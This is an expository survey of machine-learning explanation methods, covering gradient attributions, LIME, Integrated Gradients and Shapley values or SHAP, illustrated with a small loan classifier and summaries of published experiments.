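In the second experiment, the classifier was harder to imitate because each instance was a 256-pixel image of a handwritten 2 or 8. A support vector machine classified its 100 training images without error and misclassified 5% of another 100. The Parzen window model's predictions differed from the support vector machine's on 2% of the test images. Baehrens and colleagues displayed each explanation vector as an image and then changed the digit step by step in the vector's direction. For many of the 2s,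 this added the strokes that would complete an 8 and removed ink that an 8 would not have. One supposed 2 was a dash included in the data by mistake, and its explanation showed which strokes the classifier would have needed in the image.

Some of the 8s never turned into 2s, probably because they lay deep among the other 8s. The explanations were also less distinct for test images than for training images. The evidence consists of pictures that look sensible. The 2% measures only how often the labels differed, and imitations with identical labels can have very different slopes, as the example with two applicants showed.

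The third and most substantial experiment is the mutation study that revealed the steroid exception. It used results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test that uses bacteria. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds and explained its predictions for the other 4,512. The classifier's area under the curve was 84%, meaning it ranked a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time. The researchers could differentiate the classifier's own probability, so they did not need to imitate it with another model.

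Chemists had already published lists of toxicophores, substructures that make a compound mutagenic, and of detoxifying substructures, which cancel that effect. Nine of the ten toxicophores among the features had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxifying substructures had mostly negative ones. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, those nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19 and the detoxifying substructures a mean rank of 138. The results held on ten other random splits of the data.

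The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked only 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. Steroids are known to be immune to epoxides, and in the gradients another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also appeared to have a weaker effect in steroids. This pattern was less clear, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of it.

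### What agreement with chemistry can test

The classifier was not given information about which substructures were toxic, so the result is good evidence that it had learned some real chemistry. The result is a weaker test of the explanations, because the gradient of a model's own probability is correct about the model's local slopes by definition, even if the model has learned nonsense. For example, the model had not learned that aromatic nitrosamine is dangerous, so an explanation that called it dangerous would have agreed with a chemist but misdescribed the model.

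A chemist who uses the gradient to estimate the effect of adding an epoxide also has to assume that the slope holds over a whole unit, because a molecule can't contain a fraction of an epoxide. Adding one may change the counts of other substructures too, which the partial derivative holds fixed.

Other methods also identify known toxicophores. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* (Roth, 2026) used what appears to be the same set of 6,512 compounds, but with a random forest and a neural network, and divided each prediction among fragments of the molecule. If different explanations of different models all match textbook chemistry, we can't use that match to judge which explanation describes its model best.

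A better test needs data for which the rule behind the labels is known. Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, obtained such data by replacing laboratory results with labels from the expert system Derek Nexus. It searches their compounds for 105 kinds of suspicious substructure and reports the atoms responsible. They trained networks on these labels and compared the networks' explanations with the reported atoms. This removes the errors of laboratory tests, but a network can still predict the right label using a different rule, for instance by relying on a substructure that usually accompanies the suspicious one.

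As with the asthma rule, the model may rely on a pattern that does not reflect a real cause. The weaker effect of aliphatic nitrosamine in steroids is therefore only a hypothesis. By the standard in *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction*, it still needs support from experiments or other independent biological evidence.

### Where the gradient runs out

A gradient is zero where the predicted probability is at its maximum, so it can miss a feature that determines the class. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, and only the horizontal position matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of the assigned class is at its peak, so the explanation is the zero vector and gives the horizontal position no importance.

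Their remedy is to use second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, and its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the probability of leaving the class curves upwards most. Suppose this probability is 1 − exp(−a²), whatever the value of b. At a = 0 both first derivatives are zero. The second derivative is 2 for a and 0 for b, so this eigenvector points along a. It doesn't show whether to increase or decrease a, since either change leads out of the class.

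If the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero and the remedy fails, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have recently used second derivatives again to explain language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that second derivatives remain informative where gradients vanish. This is true at a peak, but their own example of a saturated function, log(1 + eᶻ) for very negative z, is nearly flat, and its second derivative vanishes along with the first. Their method also hides each token and measures how the prediction changes, which doesn't depend on slopes.

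Gradients can also be misleading at the edge of the data. Far from its training data, a Gaussian process classifier returns a probability of 0.5. Where it predicts a low probability near the edge, the probability rises towards 0.5 further out, so the gradient arrow points away from the data and from every real positive example. In the triangle experiment these arrows were too short to see, and Baehrens and colleagues consider them harmless for finding the most influential features. They are less harmless when used as advice, because a refused applicant with an unusual file might be told to make it more unusual.

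A single odd training example distorts the gradient around it more than it distorts the prediction, so Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients over a small box around the instance being explained.

### Later gradient methods

Gradient explanations became popular with neural networks because training a network already requires back-propagation, an efficient method for computing derivatives. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to compute the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel of a photograph, and displayed the sizes of the derivatives as a map of the image. They cited Baehrens and colleagues for a similar technique. They used the score before it was converted into a probability, which for the sigmoid example would give (2, −1) at both instances. The maps also helped locate objects. In a 2013 competition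 the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but its network was trained only on image labels, not on object positions.

The maps were also speckled with apparently random pixels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivatives for a pixel could change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They added random noise to an image, typically about 50 times, and averaged the resulting maps, much as Baehrens and colleagues had proposed for outliers. The averaged maps looked cleaner, but Smilkov and colleagues judged them by eye because they had no known right answer to compare them with. Sarpong and Commey point out that such an average, if it keeps the signs of the derivatives, is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so a cleaner map may be faithful to a slightly different model.

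Smoothing does little to fix saturation when the flat region is wide. Another approach measures a feature's contribution instead of the model's sensitivity to it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains the difference with linear models, where the weight wᵢ is the sensitivity and the term wᵢxᵢ is the contribution. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature extends this to other models, but a feature whose value is zero then always gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if zero stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

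Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference x′ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the instance x. The attribution of feature i is

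(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

which is the change in the feature times its average slope along the way. These attributions have the property of completeness: they add up to the score minus the score at the reference. For the sigmoid example at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, they are about 0.59 for a and −0.10 for b. The sum is 0.49, the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.993, and the feature with a gradient of only 0.013 gets the credit for it.

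For the top-row loan applicant, with the all-zero applicant as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives 0.3 to income, 0.3 to debt and 0.2 to late payments. With the fourth-row applicant as the reference, income gets 0 and debt gets 0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method is the only one that meets certain natural requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They provide four new sets of requirements, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

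These later methods are less general than the 2009 method because they need access to the model's gradients. Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation, which the owner of a neural network can easily run but an outsider who can only submit inputs cannot. It also doesn't help with a random forest, whose output changes in jumps.

Someone without access to a classifier's internals can estimate its gradient from its scores. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) nudges the instance in many random directions, measures how much the score changes, and combines the directions in proportion to those changes. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, found that estimated gradients saturate just as exact ones do, so they estimated gradients along the path of Integrated Gradients. Zhang, Feng and colleagues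 (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, applied a similar idea to GPT-Vision, a closed commercial model.

If a lender's website returns only "approve" or "refuse", however, almost every small change to the input leaves the answer unchanged, and the estimated gradient is then zero. The Parzen window imitation can still explain the decision, because it learns from labelled points on both sides of the boundary.

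## How does LIME explain a decision with a simple local model?

The Parzen window model has to imitate a classifier across the whole range of its inputs, even when only one decision needs explaining. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a much simpler model that has to match the classifier only near the instance being explained. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

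### From altered copies to a linear model

LIME starts by dividing the instance into parts that a person can recognise, which need not be the features the classifier uses. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, but LIME works with the presence or absence of each word. For an image, it uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method then has five steps:

1. Make altered copies of the instance by removing parts at random. In a text, the words disappear; in an image, the patches turn grey. Each copy z comes with a list z′ of ones and zeros that records which parts are still there.
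2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D(x, z) from the instance x:

   π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

This function is the kernel, and σ is its width. With a small σ, only close copies get much weight.
4. Select K parts with the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many to zero.
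5. Fit a linear model g to the scores, using only these K parts and the weights from step 3. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

In general form, the explanation is the model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how badly g imitates the classifier near the instance, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite if g uses more than K parts. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so steps 4 and 5 approximate it.

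The score can also be 1 or 0, for "approve" or "refuse". LIME can learn something from a lender's website that returns only a label, because it removes whole parts of the input instead of changing them slightly. In 2016, LIME running on a laptop took less than three seconds to explain a decision of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for a decision of a large image classifier.

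### How near is "near"?

The loan classifier has only eight possible inputs, so we can use each of them once instead of drawing a random sample. For the top-row applicant, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and the squared distance is the number of features removed. If the kernel is so wide that all eight inputs count equally, the best linear fit is

−0.05 + 0.3I + 0.3D + 0.2L

If σ is about 0.85, each removal multiplies the weight by 0.25, and the best fit is

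−0.284 + 0.48I + 0.48D + 0.2L

| I, D, L | Score | Fit with equal weights | Weight in the narrow kernel | Fit with the narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.876 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.676 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.396 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.396 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.196 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.196 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | −0.084 |
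| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.016 | −0.284 |

As intended, the narrow fit is more accurate at the top of the table and less accurate at the bottom. If each removed feature multiplies a row's weight by w, income and debt each have a coefficient of 0.6/(1 + w). As the kernel narrows, w approaches 0 and both coefficients approach 0.6, which is how much the model's output for this applicant would fall if either feature alone were removed. The payment record's coefficient is 0.2 at every kernel width because its effect does not depend on the other features.

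As the width shrinks, the linear model's coefficients approach 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the gradient computed earlier for this instance. With equal weights, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same values Integrated Gradients gave with the all-zero applicant as the reference. Both linear models give all eight applicants the correct label, so we can't use agreement on labels to choose the width.

The choice of weights matters more for the fourth-row applicant, who has a high income, high debt and some late payments. Here we alter a feature by switching it to its other value. With equal weights, LIME gives the high income a coefficient of +0.3, although income makes no difference to anyone with high debt. This is because 0.3 is the average difference in the model's output between all applicants with high and low incomes, rather than the difference for applicants like this one. The narrow kernel reduces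 the coefficient to +0.12, and it approaches 0 only as the kernel width does.

How local the explanation is therefore depends on the chosen σ, and the usual software default for tabular data is not very local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes a default width that grows with the number of features so that a copy with every feature altered still has about half the weight of an unaltered one. With three features, this width would give income and debt about 0.33 each in the top-row applicant's explanation, close to the equal-weight result.

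### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME could find the features a model used. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on reviews of books and DVDs, and made sure that no prediction depended on more than ten words. Each explanation method selected ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of the important words for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. The Parzen window method had low recall, probably because the classifiers had so many features. A method that removed one word at a time did badly on the trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing.

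This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a model uses, at least when the model uses few of them. It doesn't test the coefficients, because a method that found the same words but gave them the wrong signs would have had the same recall.

The next classifier, a support vector machine, sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but in LIME's explanation of one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier was right on only 57.3% of them. When they removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test messages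 but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, usually chose the better of two classifiers after seeing explanations of both. In another trial, recruits deleted words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the classifiers retrained without these words did better on the web pages. Three rounds of deletions took each chain of participants about eleven minutes. This experiment is the most convincing because the results on the web pages independently confirmed that relying on those words was a real weakness of the classifier.

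In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. The classifier called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. The ten included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

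| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. All the students saw the pictures and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The flaw was also visible in the pictures once somebody pointed to it.

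### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's copies are random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. In a series of papers, Garreau and co-authors proved that they settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, and worked out what those values are. For images and a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that the coefficient of a patch approaches

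2 × (average score when the patch is present − average score overall)

The formula also fits the loan example. The average score is 0.5 for applicants with a high income and 0.35 for all applicants, and twice the difference is 0.3.

Reassuringly, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for a linear model LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own weights. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model, so its explanation of a random forest that averages its trees is the average of its explanations of the trees. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the limit for a text model built on attention, the mechanism by which modern language models weigh the words in a text, and reports that LIME's results with default settings came very close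 to that limit.

LIME can also understate how much a decision depends on a patch. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of about 1. If it extends over five patches, each gets only about 1/16, although removing any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. This is because the other four are rarely all present in the random copies, so the fifth rarely makes a difference. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in the loan classifier, where income and debt share one effect.

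The kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found that the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2. The default for text is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg saw similar reversals in tabular data and recommended wide kernels, where the coefficients behave more regularly. But a wide kernel makes the explanation less local, so it doesn't help explain the decision about the fourth-row applicant.

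Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, showed that LIME can miss the features that matter locally when the neighbourhood is too large. They generated data with eight features, using a tree to divide the data into six regions and choosing three features to determine the label within each region. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions. When they drew the altered copies for one point from a range ten times narrower, LIME found the three features that mattered there. They knew the rule behind the data but not the rule the forest had learned. Even so, the change in results shows that the sampling range determined which features LIME ranked highest.

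### Repeated runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes such differences mainly to the random choice of copies. Zhou and colleagues add that the lasso increases this variation because it tends to select spurious features early.

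More copies help, but a narrow kernel can give almost all the weight to a few of them. Suppose an image has 20 patches and the software removes each with a probability of one half. Only about one in 5,000 copies will lose two patches or fewer. If the kernel is narrow enough to count only such copies, the explanation depends on almost no data. The number of copies required by Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee of convergence grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and exponentially as the kernel narrows. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. In their tests, however, 1,000 copies were enough to come close to the predicted values.

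Recent measurements suggest that LIME's most important features are fairly stable from run to run and the rest less so. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in US census data, with 12 features and 5,000 copies. The rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.944, where 1 means the same order, and the top three features were usually the same. Kernel SHAP, a related method that estimates Shapley values, reached 0.997 but ran the forest on about twelve times as many inputs. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images gave an agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the ranking of the ten most important patches.

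LIME's stability also depends on the classifier and the length of its input. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on classifiers that make predictions from sequences of events. LIME became less stable as the sequences got longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted trees.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. The loan example used no random sampling, so every run would give the fourth-row applicant's high income the same misleading +0.3.

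### Patches, bins and poor fits

Before LIME can explain an image, someone has to choose how to divide it into patches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this for a neural network that classifies scanned documents such as invoices and forms. Consistency here is the average correlation between the rankings from repeated runs, and R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model reproduces.

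| Patches | Consistency | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC, another general-purpose method | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain grid of 4 × 4 rectangles | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that patches should follow the document's structure. But the plain grid, which ignores that structure, was the most consistent, so the small number of patches probably matters at least as much.

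The text boxes also helped expose a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier research had shown that classifiers rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A developer who used SLIC patches would probably have missed the shortcut. The comparison covers only documents where the text boxes had already found the code, so it doesn't show how often SLIC patches find a code that the text boxes miss.

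For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training examples. A coefficient then refers to a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". Garreau and von Luxburg proved that two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. Nearly identical instances on either side of a bin boundary can get very different explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites evidence that methods based on altered copies are less consistent than gradient methods when the input changes slightly, and binning may be one reason.

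Bins can also hide a feature's effect completely. For example, a lender's score might rise steadily with income, and an applicant might have an exactly average income. With five bins, the applicant falls in the middle one, and copies in other bins are above it as often as below it. Their average score equals that of the copies in the middle bin, so income gets a coefficient of zero. With four bins, there is no middle bin, so income gets a nonzero coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this cancellation in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

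A low R² suggests that no linear model describes the classifier well near the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users an estimate of the fit, which would be useful because the fit can be poor. In Patel's results, the median R² was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. The median rose to about 0.62 with LIME's default bins.

But a good fit isn't enough either. In the loan example, R² is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.90 with the narrow kernel, yet neither linear model shows that a high income helps only if debt is low. The chosen parts also can't express some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain.

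### Repairs

Knab and colleagues sort the many variants of LIME by the step each one changes and the problem it addresses: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or speed. They warn that these problems are linked, so fixing one can make another worse.

Some variants calculate how many copies are needed. Whenever the lasso is about to add a feature, the method of Zhou and colleagues tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a fresh sample. If not, it calculates how many more copies to draw and starts again. The number of copies needs an upper limit because two equally important features, such as income and debt in the top-row explanation, would never produce a clear leader. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) describes BayesLIME, which estimates the uncertainty of each explanation and how many more copies are needed to reduce it. BayesLIME was significantly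 more stable than LIME on all four datasets tested.

Another variant, DLIME, replaces the random copies with groups of similar training examples, so repeated runs give identical results. *OptiLIME* cautions that DLIME may imitate the classifier badly where there are few training examples. An applicant with an unusual file would get a reproducible explanation based on people who are not much like them. *BayLIME* (2020) combines the random copies with prior knowledge about which features matter. This can make the result more stable, but it also brings in information that did not come from the classifier. MAPLE, which *BayLIME* also describes, keeps the linear model but uses a random forest to weight each example.

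None of these changes helps when a linear model can't fit the classifier's behavior near the instance. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, replaced the linear model with a small decision tree, which can represent image parts that matter only in combination. In one example, an image network gave a probability of 0.479 that a photograph showed a table lamp. The tree estimated 0.431 and the linear model 0.626. The evidence is a few such cases, and Shi and colleagues measured the error only at the original instance, where a deep enough tree can match almost any score.

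A tree with six leaves reproduces all eight of the lender's scores exactly, but the kernel width still affects which feature the tree should test first. With equal weights, income and debt are equally good first tests. If the tree starts with income, the path for the applicant in the fourth row includes their high income, which is irrelevant. With the narrow kernel, debt is the better first test, and the path becomes "debt is high, some late payments: score 0.1".

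## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among the features?

LIME gives the top-row applicant's high income a coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the kernel width. Other researchers tried to settle such numbers by first stating the conditions that a fair division of the score must meet. This work began with a simpler method, proposed by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko in 2008, which omits one feature at a time and measures how far the score falls. They compared the model's output with its average output over the other values that the omitted feature could take.

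For the loan classifier, suppose that omitting a feature means setting it to 0. The top-row applicant's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the high income, to 0.3 without the low debt, and to 0.7 without the clean payment record. These drops of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 1.4, but the applicant scores only 0.8 more than someone with none of the three advantages, because the method counts the joint effect of income and debt twice.

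Omitting one feature at a time makes the opposite mistake when either of two features is enough by itself to produce the result. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certain to be 1 if either value is hidden, so the method assigns no importance to either. The lender's refusals have this form. An applicant with a low income, high debt and some late payments scores 0.1. Raising only the income or lowering only the debt would leave the score at 0.1, so changing one feature at a time attributes none of the refusal to either, although changing both would raise the score to 0.7.

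### From single omissions to Shapley's rule

Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of features. Their earlier version retrained the classifier for each subset, but in 2010 they kept the same classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the features outside the subset.

With both values hidden, "1 OR 1" has a 3/4 probability of being 1, since three of the four possible pairs give 1. Revealing either value raises the probability by 1/4, to certainty. Revealing both also raises it by 1/4, which is 1/4 less than the sum of their separate contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat this shortfall as an interaction of −1/4 and divide it equally between the two values. Each value gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, so the two shares add up to the total rise of 1/4.

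They proved that this way of sharing out interactions always gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games. In such a game, each group S of players can earn an amount v(S), and the question is how to divide what all the players earn together. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

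φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the same number results from adding the features one by one in every order and averaging what feature i adds. For the top-row applicant, starting from the all-zero score of 0.1, there are six orders.

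| Order of adding | Income adds | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, late payments | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| income, late payments, debt | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| debt, income, late payments | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| debt, late payments, income | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| late payments, income, debt | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| late payments, debt, income | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

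Whichever of income and debt comes second gets the whole 0.6, and each comes second in half of the orders. The averages add up to 0.8, as they should.

Integrated Gradients gave the same three numbers with the all-zero applicant as the reference, and it always matches the Shapley value for a formula like the lender's, a sum of products of different features. LIME with equal weights also gave these numbers, but only because no more than two features interact. For Garreau and Mardaoui's detector, which needs five image patches at once, LIME gave each patch about 1/16, whereas the Shapley value for each is 1/5.

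Shapley showed that his rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total. For attributions, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each share is the sum of the shares in those games.

The loan formula shows why only one division satisfies these properties. Its score has two parts: 0.2 for a clean payment record, and 0.6 for having both a high income and low debt. By the dummy property, income and debt get no share of the first part, and the payment record gets no share of the second. Efficiency and symmetry then require income and debt to get 0.3 each from the second part, and additivity requires each feature's shares of the two parts to be added. Any game can be written as a sum of parts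 like these, although some may be negative.

### What the SHAP theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the Shapley value to a much larger audience under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

As in LIME, the ones and zeros in z′ record which features are present. Six existing methods produced explanations of this form. Three of them already used Shapley values. The others were LIME and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties:

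- Local accuracy: with all features present, g gives exactly the model's output for the instance.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its attribution doesn't fall.

Building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, they proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME usually doesn't satisfy local accuracy. For example, neither of its linear models for the top-row applicant gave exactly 0.9.

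The theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for what happens to the model's input when a feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the features that are present, and usually approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey list three common definitions of v(S), and the choice among them can change every attribution. If absent features take random values instead of zeros, the top-row applicant's Shapley values are 0.225, 0.225 and 0.1.

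The theorem also does not determine which output to explain. If the lender explains the label instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the same applicant's values are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for late payments. The theorem assumes that the explanation should be a sum with one term per feature.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, because each symptom adds 5 when counted first and subtracts 3 when counted second, which averages to 1. In another case, three men together earned a dollar for each question answered by the best of them. They had answered five, four and none, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed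 much better with Shapley values than with the other methods. But only 30 people judged the sickness score and 52 the winnings, and they were judging what is a fair division, so the results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Shapley values from a regression

LIME's explanations have the required additive form, so some choice of weights should make its regression produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found these weights and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. Econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988.

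The regression has to match the model exactly with no features present and with all of them present. This fixes φ₀ at v(∅) and the sum of the attributions at the total rise. Subject to that, it minimises the squared error over all the other subsets:

Σ w(|S|) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ over the features i in S)²

To find the right weights w, compare two features i and j. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of credit from j to i must leave the error unchanged. Subsets that contain both features or neither don't notice the move, so only subsets with exactly one of them matter. If T stands for any subset with neither, the condition becomes

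φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ w(|T| + 1) · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})) / Σ w(|T| + 1)

In other words, the difference between the two attributions is a weighted average of how much the score changes when i takes the place of j. Subtracting the Shapley formulas for i and j gives the same kind of average, with weights |T|!(d − |T| − 2)!/(d − 1)!. The two averages are equal if a subset of s features has the weight

w(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

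where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. If all the differences between attributions agree, and their sum agrees too, then the attributions are the same.

With the lender's three features, the formula gives all six remaining subsets the same weight, 1/3. Income and debt play identical roles, so both get some number a, which leaves 0.8 − 2a for late payments. The squared errors add up to

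2a² + 2(2a − 0.6)² + 2(a − 0.6)²

which is smallest at a = 0.3. Late payments then get 0.2, in agreement with the table of orders.

With more features, the weights differ widely. For ten features, a subset with only one feature present or only one missing gets 70 times the weight of a subset with five present. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives the least weight to the copies with almost everything removed. The Shapley weights follow from the properties, so there is no kernel width to choose, but they make the explanation less local because it has to account for the whole distance between the instance and the reference.

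### The cost of all those subsets

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which means 8 scores for three features, about a billion for 30, and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the attribution of a feature by sampling instead:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random instance y.
2. Build a copy of y in which every feature that comes before feature i in the order takes its value from the instance being explained.
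3. Give feature i its value from that instance too, and record how much the score changes.
4. Repeat, and average the changes.

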